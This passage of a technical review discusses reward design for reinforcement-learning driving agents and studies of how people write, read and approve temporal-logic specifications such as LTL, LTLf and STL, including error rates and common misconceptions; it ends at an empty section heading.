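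Prices don't settle every disagreement. What people are willing to pay depends partly on what they have, so a reward based on it could treat noise or delay as cheaper in a poor district than in a rich one. But people can check a price against evidence from outside the training run, which they can't do with a weight chosen because the agent learned well with it. In 2023 Knox and colleagues knew of no driving research that had trained an agent with a reward based on prices.

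### Driving rewards since the audit

Abouelazm and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the rewards they reviewed still added their terms together, with or without weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) repeated the audit's advice to reward outcomes, but defended shaping as effective until a better method is found. It also warned that combining a lane-centre hint with a safety reward can leave a car stuck behind slower traffic.

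*CaRL* is the clearest attempt to do without hints. Jaeger and colleagues reward the car only for the percentage of the route it completes. They multiply that reward by a factor below 1 for lesser offences, such as speeding, and end the run after a collision. A car can therefore earn at most 100 points, and it earns nothing for waiting at a light.

Whether this works depends on the learner. Jaeger and colleagues compared two batch sizes for PPO, which updates its policy from batches of experience. The benchmark's driving score combines route completion with penalties for offences.

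| Reward | Score with batches of 256 | Score with batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (many hints) | 34 | 2 |
| *CaRL* (route completion) | 21 | 38 |

A team that tested only the smaller batches would have concluded that driving agents need hints. With batches of 16,384 and 30 times as much training data as earlier work, agents trained with the simple reward scored 64. A hand-written, rule-based planner scored 73, but it had information about the test scenarios that the trained agents lacked.

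*CaRL*'s reward still fails the crash test. A collision subtracts 1 point and ends the run, so a car that crashes halfway gets 49 points and a parked car gets 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty small so that an untrained car is not punished for starting to drive. They also designed the reward to have the same best policy as the benchmark's score. That score also ranks a car that crashes halfway above a parked car, which gets 0. Because the reward counts every metre equally, it rates the two taxi services the same. It has no term for time, and Jaeger and colleagues rely on the discount factor to encourage faster driving, which makes the discount factor part of the objective again.

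Later papers adopt parts of the audit's advice. *CRAFT* (2026) separates a dense reward for progress and rule-following from a sparse one for safety. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) varies the weight of its progress hint with the stage of training, which resembles the audit's suggestion to phase hints out. But the formula divides the hint by speed and limits its size, so the hint is not a plain difference in potential and does not cancel. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) multiplies progress by penalties, so a car that makes no progress cannot collect reward for good lane position. The penalties still include distance from a reference path, so a moving car loses reward when it swings wide around a cyclist.

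*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives 1 point for reaching a goal. For a collision, it subtracts between 0 and 3 points plus a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second, so the largest penalty at 15 metres per second is 4.5 points. If a collision ends the drive and the smaller terms are ignored, parking scores higher than crashing, so the reward passes the first test. But the indifference point is only four or five successful drives per crash, about the same as for the intersection reward in the audit.

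Other researchers learn the reward from data, particularly for qualities that are hard to write down. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys such methods. One of them trains its reward model on scores from an existing driving metric, so the model can have the same omissions as the metric. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that learning a reward from expert driving takes a lot of good data, and that the learned reward generalizes poorly and is hard to explain. Knox and colleagues add that nobody can fully check a learned reward without already knowing the right one. The crash test and indifference points still apply to learned rewards, because they need only the returns for a few drives, not a readable formula.

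## Turning an English requirement into a temporal formula

Writing a temporal formula means translating a requirement, usually an English sentence, into G, F, X and U. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to study how well people do this after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, though the audience knew some LTL.

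### Two studies of people writing formulas

The 2022 study had four rounds over two years. In round 1, 90 students in an applied logic course at a US university answered questions about LTL and wrote new ones for each other. The students' questions helped reveal what beginners find hard, which experts often overlook. The researchers then reworked the most revealing questions for the later rounds.

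Round 2 surveyed 57 students who took the same course a year later. Round 3 surveyed 29 researchers who had met LTL before, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods. In round 4, 11 more students explained their reasoning aloud on a video call while they answered. The writing questions described a panel with a red, a green and a blue light, or in round 4 a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight. There were five requirements:

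| Requirement | A correct formula |
|---|---|
| Whenever red is on, it is off one state later and on again two states later | G(red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red)) |
| Red is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first | ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red) |
| Red is never on for three states in a row | G ¬(red ∧ X red ∧ X X red) |
| Whenever red is on, blue is on at that moment or later | G(red → F blue) |
| Red is on for zero or more states, then goes off for good | red U G ¬red |

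In rounds 2 and 4, 47% of the students' formulas were wrong. So were 28% of the researchers' formulas in round 3.

In a second study, published in 2024, Greenman and colleagues added questions about LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces. They surveyed students in two years of a UK course on self-programming agents, people connected with a symposium on LTLf in AI, and a US class on embedded systems, which answered before and after its LTL lecture.

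| Group | People | Requirements per person | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2022 study** | | | |
| US logic students, round 2 | 57 | 5 | 47% |
| Researchers, round 3 | 29 | 2 | 28% |
| US logic students, round 4 | 11 | 5 | 47% |
| **2024 study** | | | |
| UK students, 2023 | 22 | 5, each in LTL and LTLf | 21% |
| UK students, 2024 | 18 | 5, each in LTL and LTLf | 25% |
| Symposium on LTLf | 24 | 2, each in LTL and LTLf | 34% |
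| US embedded systems students, before the lecture | 31 | 2 | 66% |
| The same class, after the lecture | 24 | 5 | 63% |

These percentages shouldn't be used to rank the groups. The specialists at the symposium did worse than the UK students, but the UK students had just had lectures on both logics and had practised on the earlier LTL questions as homework. Symposium attendees had 15 minutes for the whole survey, though some finished later, and each got two of the five requirements at random. People who answered in both logics often made the same mistake in each, and it was counted twice. The embedded systems students improved by only three points after their lecture, but their second survey had harder questions.

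At least a fifth of the formulas were wrong in every group, including the two made up largely of researchers, even though each requirement fits in one sentence.

### How the researchers classified the errors

In rounds 2 and 4 of the 2022 study, a program checked whether each formula was logically equivalent to a correct one, so an unusual but correct formula counted as right. The researchers checked round 3 by hand because they had let participants use any notation.

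A program can detect that a formula is wrong but cannot determine why. Two of the researchers therefore labelled wrong answers independently, compared their labels and revised the label definitions, repeating this for eight rounds. In a final test on 28 formulas, their agreement was 0.91 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two people always agree. One researcher then labelled the remaining answers, and the other spot-checked them. The 2024 study extended the same list of labels and reached kappas of 0.79 and 0.83 on smaller samples.

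The table gives the number of formulas with each label in the 2022 study. One formula can have several.

| Error in the written formula | Round 2 (students) | Round 3 (researchers) | Round 4 (students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" missing or added | 47 | 7 | 10 |
| Too little required in some other way | 30 | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong or extra G, F or U | 22 | 1 | 2 |
| Right under another reasonable reading | 18 | 1 | 0 |
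| Condition applied to the wrong state | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| "Eventually" missing or added | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong connective or proposition | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Anything else | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The 47% error rate for round 2 is somewhat too high because of the formulas in the fourth row. Some students took "Blue will turn on" to mean that blue must be off now and on later, while the researchers meant only that it must be on now or later. Leaving out those 18 formulas would lower the error rate to about 41%. The researchers reworded the questions for round 3, and almost no formulas received that label.

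### A missing "always"

The commonest error in all three rounds was to leave out G. One participant wrote the first requirement in the list of five as

red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red)

Without a G in front, a formula applies only to the first state. In the trace off, on, on, …, each word describes the red light in one state, and the last state repeats forever. Red is off in the first state, so the condition "if red is on" is not met and the formula is true. But the trace violates the requirement, because red comes on and stays on. The correct formula puts the whole expression inside G( ).

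A writer can also omit a G inside the formula. If someone writes the fifth requirement as red U ¬red instead of red U G ¬red, the trace on, off, on … satisfies the formula as soon as the light first goes off, even though the light then comes back on for good. In every round, at least one answer to each of the five requirements lacked an outer or an inner G.

The same error, leaving out "always", appears outside these surveys. Jovanovic and Sullivan (2024), in *Right or Wrong*, analysed exercises in Alloy, a language for modelling software designs that includes temporal operators. In one exercise, students had to state that a protected file is never sent to the trash. One student wrote a formula meaning "no file is both protected and in the trash", which constrained only the first state. Adding "always" in front fixed it. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) report in *A Misconception-Driven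 Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* that a missing "always" was also the most common error among about 254 users of an online LTL tutor.

The consequences for an agent can be severe. Suppose an author wants an agent to reach a goal and stay out of lava, and writes

F goal ∧ ¬lava

If the agent starts on solid ground, ¬lava is true before it moves, and nothing it does afterwards can make that part of the formula false. A planner that looks for the shortest route will therefore send the agent through the lava whenever that is shorter, and the path will still satisfy the formula. The correct formula is F goal ∧ G ¬lava. Testing the agent on a map where the shortest route avoids the lava would not reveal the mistake.

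Omitting an inner G can make a permanent ban temporary. The rule "once the alarm has rung, stay out of the lava" is G(alarm → G ¬lava). Without the inner G, it becomes G(alarm → ¬lava), which forbids lava only while the alarm is ringing, so the agent can enter after the alarm stops.

A reward function applies at every step by default, whereas a condition in a temporal formula needs an explicit "always" to do so. For example, a penalty of 100 points for standing in lava applies at every step the agent stands there. An engineer who is used to rewards may expect a condition in a formula to work the same way, although neither study tested this.

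### A missing "eventually"

An author who leaves F out of the formula for the fourth requirement, G(red → F blue), gets G(red → blue). Suppose only red is on in the first state of a trace, only blue in the second, and no light after that. The trace meets the requirement because blue comes on after red, but G(red → blue) is false because blue is not on at the same moment as red.

This error usually has the opposite effect to a missing "always". If x holds in every state, it holds now, and if it holds now, it holds at least once from now on. Replacing G x with x therefore makes a requirement weaker, while replacing F x with x makes it stricter. (Under a "not", or to the left of an arrow, the effects are reversed.)

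A formula that is too weak may let the machine do something the author meant to forbid. If the formula is too strict, anything the machine does to satisfy it will still be acceptable, but there may be no way to satisfy it. Suppose a delivery robot must visit each customer at some point after the customer calls. Without the F, the robot must already be with the customer at the moment of the call. If two customers in different places call at once, no behaviour satisfies the formula. A planner will then report that there is no plan, which is inconvenient but makes the error easy to notice.

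Many wrong formulas are too weak in one respect and too strict in another. Among the LTL formulas that Jovanovic and Sullivan studied, 3,594 were wrong but had no syntax or type errors. Of these, 51% were both too weak and too strict, 28% were just too weak, and 21% were just too strict. Almost four in five therefore allowed something that the requirement ruled out.

### An unconstrained beginning

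Many people, including specialists, wrote the requirement that red is on exactly once as

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

In words, red is on at some moment and stays off afterwards. This describes the end of the trace correctly but doesn't restrict what happens earlier. The trace on, off, on, off … makes the formula true because the third state satisfies the condition under F, even though red has been on twice. The correct formula, ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), requires red to stay off until its single appearance.

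In the 2024 study, 14 people made this error in a total of 24 answers, because most made it in both LTL and LTLf. Eight of the answers came from the symposium. In the 2022 study, two formal methods researchers and 15 students made it. Greenman and colleagues also found it in a robotics paper and in talks.

F only requires that the formula after it hold in some state, which need not be the first red one. These authors seem to think that F picks out the first red state and applies the rest of the formula there. A pharmacy robot that must dispense a dose exactly once can satisfy a formula of this form by dispensing three doses and then stopping.

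Four students in round 2 tried to constrain the beginning and the end separately:

(¬red U red) ∧ F(red → X G ¬red)

The first part requires red to come on at some point. Greenman and colleagues explain that the second part may refer to a different red state, so red can go on and off in between. The formula is even weaker than that. An "if … then" statement is true wherever its condition is false, so any state with red off satisfies the second part. The whole formula is therefore true of a trace in which red is on, then off, then on forever.

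Some students left out a different constraint, apparently because they assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula requires it to change, as a variable in a program keeps its value. On that assumption, F ¬red would be enough to say that red goes off for good. In LTL, whatever the formula does not constrain can change at every step, so the light can come back on immediately. To require that red eventually stays off, the author has to write F G ¬red.

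A related answer in the 2024 study used G F ¬green to describe a green light that is on for a while and then goes off permanently. This formula requires only that the light be off infinitely often, so a light that blinks forever also satisfies it.

### Extra operators inside "until"

In round 2, 22 formulas had a wrong or extra G, F or U. A common one was

(G red) U ¬red

The author probably wanted red to stay on until it goes off. The formula red U ¬red already expresses this, because U requires its left side to hold in every state before the right side becomes true. The extra G requires red to stay on forever from each of those earlier states, so the trace on, on, off … fits the intention but makes the formula with G false.

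Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, meaning that no trace makes it true. Under the definition of U in their appendix, however, the formula is false only for traces that start with red on. If red is off in the first state, the right side is true immediately and there are no earlier states where the left side must hold, so the formula is true whatever happens next. It is therefore equivalent to ¬red, "red is off in the first state".

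No plan can satisfy an unsatisfiable formula, so the author learns that something is wrong when the planner fails. But (G red) U ¬red is already satisfied if the light is off at the start, so the planner may then do anything.

The 2024 study found two more formulas of this kind:

| Requirement | Wrong formula | What it means | Trace that exposes it | A correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green is on for zero or more states, then off for good | (G green) U (G ¬green) | Green is never on | on, off … (should be allowed) | green U G ¬green |
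| Blue is on in at least two states | (F blue) U (F blue) | Blue is on at least once | on, off … (should be forbidden) | F(blue ∧ X F blue) |

Two students in the embedded systems class wrote the first formula, and two answers from the symposium group had the second. In LTL, a G or F on the left of U applies to the trace all the way to its end, including the part after the right side becomes true. Greenman and colleagues suggest that the people who wrote these formulas instead imagine U cutting the trace in two, with the left side applying only to the part before the cut. Under that reading, "always green, until always not green" makes sense.

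### Counting states with "next"

X refers to exactly one state, the next one, and each further X moves one state ahead. Some novices expected X X X red to cover a stretch of several states. For the requirement that red is never on for three states in a row, 11 answers from the embedded systems class had the form

G ¬(X X X red)

The three X's lead from the first state to the fourth. With the G in front, the formula forbids red in the fourth state and every later state, but does not restrict the first three. It therefore allows on, on, on, off …, which breaks the requirement, and forbids off, off, off, on, off …, which meets it. The correct formula is G ¬(red ∧ X red ∧ X X red), which refers to each of the three states. Very few answers in the later rounds of the 2022 study pointed to this error, and Greenman and colleagues suggest that it may be easy to correct.

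Two people, one of them from the symposium group, misjudged how G and X combine. They had to write that blue is on in the first state, off in the second, and so on in alternation. Their answer was

G(blue ∧ X ¬blue)

They seem to have expected G to check one pair of states and then move on to the next pair. But G applies to every state, so the second state has to be off because of the first state and on because of G, which no trace can satisfy. A correct formula is blue ∧ G(blue → (X ¬blue ∧ X X blue)), where the arrow limits the pattern to states in which blue is on.

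### Traces of the wrong length

In LTLf, an author also has to consider where a trace ends. Below, X_w stands for weak next, the variant of X that applies only if there is a next state. In the 2024 study, nine students gave this LTLf formula for the alternating light:

blue ∧ G(blue → X_w(¬blue ∧ X_w blue))

The formula accepts a trace with a single state in which blue is on. The requirement includes a second state with blue off, so the trace needs at least two states. Adding X ¬blue as another condition fixes this.

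If both weak operators were replaced with ordinary X, every state with blue on would need another state with blue on two states later. No finite trace that starts with blue on could satisfy the formula, because the trace eventually ends. The version with ordinary X is correct in LTL, but an author who copies it into an LTLf tool gets an impossible task.

The reverse mistake was to write something in LTL that only makes sense for a trace that ends. When the task was to write in LTL, if possible, that green is on in the final state, six answers were F G green. An LTL trace has no final state, so the right answer was that the requirement cannot be expressed. Some participants in the 2022 study also underestimated LTL. In the first two rounds, they answered seven times that a requirement could not be written in LTL, and all seven answers were wrong.

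### How English expresses time

The list of errors describes what is wrong with each formula but only suggests why people wrote it. Some errors clearly come from English words. The students in round 2 used a version of LTL that calls the X operator "after". In English, "after" goes between two clauses, and some students used it that way, as in "Red after (not Red)". The software treated the space before "after" as an "and", so it accepted the formula, which meant that red is on now and off in the next state. One student combined two such phrases inside an "always", which required red to be both on and off in every state. The course later renamed the operator "next_state", and the maintainers of Alloy agreed that a space would no longer count as "and".

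*Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* (Gordon, 2025) argues that English has a wider influence. Gordon reanalysed the wrong formulas from rounds 3 and 4 of the 2022 study, by which point the researchers had removed the ambiguities they had noticed. He used ideas from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people convey more than their words literally state.

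Many English sentences can describe either a habit or a single event. "The door will open when you approach" may be about every approach or only the next one. A reader usually knows from context which is meant, but a formula must include G ("always") for the habit and omit it for the single event. Gordon links eight of the researchers' 15 wrong formulas and ten of the students' 25 to this ambiguity, and almost all of them lack a G.

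English words can also suggest an order of events that their logical counterparts do not. In Gordon's example, "I got on my horse and I rode into the sunset", everyone understands "and" as "and then". The logical ∧ has no such meaning. One researcher wrote the exactly-once requirement as

¬red U (red ∧ G ¬red)

This requires red to be on and off in the same state, so no trace satisfies it. The formula is missing an X before the G. It would be right as written if ∧ meant "and then". Three of the researchers' errors were of this kind. Two students made the same mistake with "if … then", putting the consequence in the same state as the condition instead of the next state.

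Finally, a story in English moves forward in time as it is told, so each new clause takes place after the one before. Gordon traces two of the researchers' errors to this. One of them wrote the first requirement in the list of five as

F red → X(¬red ∧ X red)

X counts from the state where the formula starts, here the first state, but the author probably meant it to count from the moment red comes on. If red is off in the first state and then alternates forever, the requirement is met, but the formula is false because red is on in the second state.

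Gordon links 12 of the 25 student errors and 12 of the 15 researcher errors to these features of English. The larger share among researchers is plausible, since people who know the operators well should make fewer errors of other kinds. But that share is based on only 15 formulas, and Gordon alone assigned the labels after seeing the answers, applying one whenever it could explain part of an error. Gordon acknowledges that some errors may have been random slips. Some participants may also have been non-native speakers, for whom such implied meanings are harder.

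Prasad and colleagues offer a competing explanation for the missing "always": a misconception about the logic, in which people expect a G to apply even where nobody has written one. Someone with this misconception understands the English sentence correctly but thinks the formula already covers every state. Gordon's explanation implies that specification writers should learn to ask whether a sentence describes a habit, while this one implies that they should learn what a formula means without a G.

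An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some participants sentences containing "at every moment". If these participants left out G just as often, English would be an unlikely cause. The existing data give slightly more support to the logic as the cause, because people left out G even though two of the five requirements begin with "whenever", which normally signals repetition. Gordon replies that even "whenever" can refer to a single unknown occasion, as in "Whenever Tom commits that fix I must merge".

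### With a program that checks the formula

Participants in Greenman and colleagues' studies worked without the tools engineers normally have. The round 2 survey encouraged students to check the grammar of their formulas but not the meaning. The lack of tools probably led to more errors than occur in practice. The simple subject matter probably led to fewer, since a real system has far more than three lights and its requirements interact.

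The Alloy exercises give some idea of what a checker can do. Master's students at two Portuguese universities submitted formulas to a website, which compared each one with a hidden correct formula. If the two were not equivalent, the site displayed a counterexample, a run that satisfied only one of them. The students could then revise and resubmit. In Jovanovic and Sullivan's data, only 24% of 6,269 LTL submissions were correct, but that figure includes every failed draft, even those with syntax errors. A more useful measure is the share of attempts that eventually succeeded, where an attempt is all of a student's submissions for one exercise in one session.

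| Exercise set | Right first time | Right eventually | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and a trash can | 41% | 81% | 19% |
| Train station | 23% | 61% | 39% |

The counterexamples seem to have helped a great deal, since the share of correct answers at least doubled after the first submission. Students still abandoned between a fifth and two fifths of their attempts, after about eight submissions on average. The exercises also required Alloy's notation for sets and relations, so not all of these failures were errors in temporal logic.

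An author outside a classroom has less help than these students, because there is no correct formula to compare theirs with. A checker can compare the formula with a model of the system, but Greenman and colleagues point out that both may contain the same mistake, in which case no counterexample appears. The author can instead write a few traces by hand, some that the requirement should allow and some that it should forbid, and test the formula on them. Jovanovic and Sullivan describe a testing tool for Alloy, AUnit, that works this way. Short traces are often enough. Of the examples above, only the light that alternates forever needed more than five different states. But the author has to think of the right traces, and someone who forgets that a light may come on twice is unlikely to test a trace in which it does.

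### Right answers from wrong ideas

The error rates count only wrong formulas, and a correct formula does not prove that its author understands the language. Greenman and colleagues give the example

(x U y) ∧ F y

This is equivalent to x U y, so it counts as correct wherever x U y is the right answer. But the F y is redundant, because U already requires y to happen. Someone who adds it may believe that x U y is also true when x holds forever and y never happens. The researchers found some evidence of such misconceptions when they spot-checked correct answers, but they did not count them.

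The same belief would produce a wrong formula in another task. Suppose an alarm must keep sounding until somebody enters a code, but nobody has to enter it. An author who misunderstands U in this way would write alarm U code and think it complete. The formula requires somebody to enter the code eventually, so an alarm that sounds forever violates it, even though the author meant to allow that.

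## Reading a formula and approving it

A second reader can catch a wrong formula only by understanding what it requires. In both of their studies, Greenman and colleagues therefore tested people on reading formulas as well as writing them.

### Reading and matching

In the reading task, participants translated a formula into English. In the matching task, they judged whether a single trace satisfied a formula. The table gives the share of wrong answers, with the writing task for comparison.

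| Group | Matching | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2022 study** | | | |
| US logic students, round 2 | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, round 3 | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| US logic students, round 4 | 14% | 24% | 47% |
| **2024 study** | | | |
| UK students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| UK students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium on LTLf | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| US embedded systems students, before the lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
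| The same class, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The 2022 matching figures include only the answers the researchers linked to a particular error, so the true rates may be slightly higher. In all eight groups, matching was the easiest task and writing the hardest. Guessing explains part of the gap, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

The commonest writing error, a missing "always", has a counterpart in reading. One of the formulas was

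red → X X X red

The formula has no G, so it requires only that if red is on in the first state, it is on again three states later. Many participants described it as a rule about every moment at which red is on. In rounds 3 and 4, this formula accounts for eight of the nine reading errors that involved "always". A second reader is a weaker check than it seems, because the reader may share the writer's misconception, mentally supply a G that the writer forgot, and approve the wrong formula.

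Readers of LTLf, the version for traces that end, missed a more drastic consequence. Seven answers in the 2024 study described

G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red))

as a blinking light, and several added that the trace needs at least three states. But the last red state of a finite trace has no red state after it, so the formula can hold only if red is never on.

### Two misreadings of "until"

The formula red U blue requires blue to come on at some point, and red to be on in every state before that. Greenman and colleagues found two misconceptions about it. Some people think blue never has to come on as long as red stays on, and others think red must go off when blue comes on. The table shows what each misconception implies for three traces whose last state repeats forever.

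| Trace | Correct answer | If blue need never come on | If red must go off when blue comes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, red, blue … | true | true | true |
| red, red, red … | false | true | false |
| red, red, red and blue … | true | true | false |

Half of the round 2 students, nine of the 11 round 4 students and two of the researchers showed the belief that the second condition is optional. The belief that the first condition must stop was rarer, appearing in 21 reading answers and 11 matching answers across the three rounds but in none of the written formulas. In the 2024 study, most of the evidence for both beliefs came from the embedded systems class, whose students were new to LTL.

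One of the 2022 reading questions can expose both beliefs:

(red U blue) ∧ G red

The formula means that red is always on and blue comes on at least once. A reader will take it to mean only "red is always on" if they think blue is optional, and will find it contradictory if they think red must turn off.

The English word "until" can lead readers to the second belief. *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk on these misconceptions by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), compares two sentences about a robot. If the robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full, it may still stay there afterwards. If its motor is always on until it reaches the destination, most people would expect the motor to stop on arrival. A reviewer who expects the same from the logic will approve motor U destination, which allows the motor to keep running after the robot arrives. The correct formula is motor U (¬motor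 ∧ destination).

A reviewer who believes the second condition of U ("until") is optional approves formulas that are too strict, such as alarm U code for an alarm that may sound forever.

### Why one trace is easier to judge

A person matching a formula to a trace applies the definitions to a handful of states and gets one answer, while someone writing a formula has to make it give the right answer for every possible trace, including those they have not imagined.

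A misconception also causes a wrong answer in the matching task only if the right and wrong meanings differ on the given trace. The first trace in the table above would expose neither belief about "until". Someone who thinks F(red ∧ X G ¬red) means "exactly once" will correctly accept a trace in which red is on once and reject one in which it is never on. Only a trace in which red is on in more than one state and then goes off for good reveals the mistake. Greenman and colleagues warn that small changes to their traces might have changed the answers, so a low error rate in matching does not prove that people understand the operators.

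Reading falls between the two. The reader has to describe all the traces that satisfy a formula, but the description can be vague. Someone who translates red U green as "red is on until green is on" has only repeated the operator's name, which doesn't show what they think "until" means. Greenman and colleagues added the matching task after round 1 partly for this reason. Because vague answers can hide misunderstandings, the error rates for reading may be too low.

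### Approving a specification for a robot

To approve a formula, a reviewer has to understand what it means and decide whether every behaviour it allows is acceptable. Many researchers assume that people can do this. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable by people. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

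Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 adults. Most were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also invited members of formal methods research groups. Participants learned the rules of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, in which a blue agent had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. They also learned to read signal temporal logic (STL) and practised with feedback.

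Each participant then judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. A case consisted of a map and a specification for the blue agent's movements. Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
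- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants preferred the English text to the other formats, but neither the format nor the length of the specification significantly affected accuracy. The English text had no unfamiliar symbols, so such symbols cannot be the whole problem.

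**Bias towards approval.** Participants usually recognised valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This error is especially serious for a reviewer because it lets unsafe specifications through.

The scoring may exaggerate the bias, because participants who correctly sensed that a specification was bad but picked the wrong reason got no credit, while "valid" required no choice of reason. Siu and colleagues also looked for the bias in the matching answers from the 2022 LTL study, and found that participants did worse on traces that break the formula than on traces that satisfy it. But nine of the 14 errors counted in round 4 came from the belief that the second half of "until" is optional, which makes people accept traces they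 should reject. That misconception could explain much of the difference even if people have no general tendency to approve.

Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. On average they were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful for judging whether an answer was right. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

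People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores among the 13 varied widely. Siu and colleagues point out that experts seldom check specifications by hand. They suspect that people trained to find ways around rules, such as auditors, might do better than people trained to write them.

### A specification that looks safe

A reviewer can understand every symbol in a formula and still approve a bad specification, as this made-up example shows. A robot starts in the bottom left corner of a grid, at column 0, row 0. Its goal is at column 6, row 0, and a guard stands at column 3, row 0. At each step the robot moves one square up, down, left or right, or waits. It must reach the goal within 30 steps and must never enter a square next to the guard, including diagonally.

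STL writes time limits as subscripts. F with the subscript [0,30] means "at some point in the next 30 steps", and G with the same subscript means "throughout the next 30 steps". Someone proposes this specification:

$$F_{[0,30]}(\text{column}=6\wedge\text{row}=0)\;\wedge\;F_{[0,10]}(\text{row}\ge 2)$$

The robot must reach the goal within 30 steps and get to row 2 or higher within the first ten. Row 2 is just beyond the guard's reach, so the formula seems to describe a detour.

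| Trajectory | Satisfies the formula | Stays away from the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Up to row 2, across to column 6, down to the goal | yes | yes |
| Waits for three steps, then does the same | yes | yes |
| Up to row 3, across to column 6, down to the goal | yes | yes |
| Up to row 2, back down to row 1, across to column 6, down to the goal | yes | **no** |

The last trajectory passes directly above the guard. The formula requires the robot to visit row 2, but not to be there while it passes. A correct version replaces the second part with a rule about the dangerous columns:

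$$G_{[0,30]}\big((2\le\text{column}\le 4)\rightarrow\text{row}\ge 2\big)$$

A reviewer who pictures a sensible robot will think of the first trajectory and probably the next two. The last one does not come to mind because nobody who wanted the robot to succeed would choose it. But a planner has no reason to avoid it. It takes ten steps, the same as the first, so even a planner that looks for the shortest route might choose it.

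### Making reviewers show their work

Teachers often ask students to work through examples because it makes them think harder. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether this also helps people check specifications. The 55 participants again came mostly from the general public. In this game, an agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications, all shown as formulas, as "valid" or "invalid".

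A control group of 17 simply answered, while another 34 people had to draw trajectories first. They had to draw three trajectories that satisfied the specification and won before they could call it valid, or one that satisfied it and lost before they could call it invalid. For 16 of them, a program rejected any trajectory that broke the specification; the other 18 got no such feedback. The remaining four participants thought aloud, and the researchers analysed them separately.

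| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew trajectories, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew trajectories, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

These figures leave out eight people who gave up. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Drawing trajectories took people about twice as long and brought no clear benefit. But with only about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point improvement. The overall average of 65% is not evidence of progress since the 2023 experiment, because guessing correctly is easier with two possible answers than with three.

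The rule for answering "valid" may have been part of the problem. A specification is unsafe if it allows even one losing trajectory, so no number of winning trajectories can prove it safe. Someone who found the first three trajectories in the table above would have met the requirement for "valid" and could have stopped. Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing examples led people to focus on a few of the possible behaviours.

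The drawings support this suspicion. Among people who got no feedback, 34% of the trajectories broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. When a specification was valid, those who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn trajectories that satisfied it, but when it was invalid, those who answered wrongly were more likely to have done so. The people who wrongly approved invalid specifications seem to have understood the constraints well enough to follow them, but they drew trajectories that ended in a win.

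One participant found a better method: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the robot could not get tagged, the participant checked whether it could fail by running out of time.

The bias towards approval did not recur in this experiment, since participants were about as accurate on invalid specifications as on valid ones. This may be because the two-answer format left no way to pick the wrong reason. The evidence for a general approval bias is therefore mixed. The evidence on confidence is more consistent, since participants in every group were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference to accuracy, but only seven participants rated their familiarity above the middle of the scale.

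### Understanding a rule and searching what it permits

The LTL and STL experiments are hard to compare directly. Most of the LTL participants had taken a course or done research that involved the logic, while most of the STL participants first encountered STL on the day of the experiment. The STL formulas were also longer, with up to 97 symbols in the second experiment. The tasks also differ in a way that would matter even if the participants and formulas were the same.

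To approve a formula, a reviewer must understand it and also search for unacceptable behaviour that satisfies it. A robot that can move in four directions or wait has 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, possible sequences of moves over 30 steps. If even one unacceptable sequence satisfies the formula, the specification is invalid. Knowing exactly what F means helps the reviewer recognise such a sequence, but not think of it.

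Reviewers still need to understand the formula. A reviewer who believes that `motor U destination` switches the motor off will wrongly conclude that the formula forbids a running motor at the destination, and will never look for a case where the motor is running there. Siu and colleagues mention an older study of Z, a formal language for specifying software, in which students correctly interpreted 89% of symbols but only 79% of logical implications and 63% of operations that the specification left incomplete.

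Later work has not overturned these findings, though none of it repeats the STL experiments. Users of the LTL tutor built by Prasad and colleagues answered 2,261 multiple-choice questions, which asked them either to choose a formula for an English sentence or to judge traces. They got 23% wrong, which fits the range in the earlier surveys.

### What a reviewer should ask for

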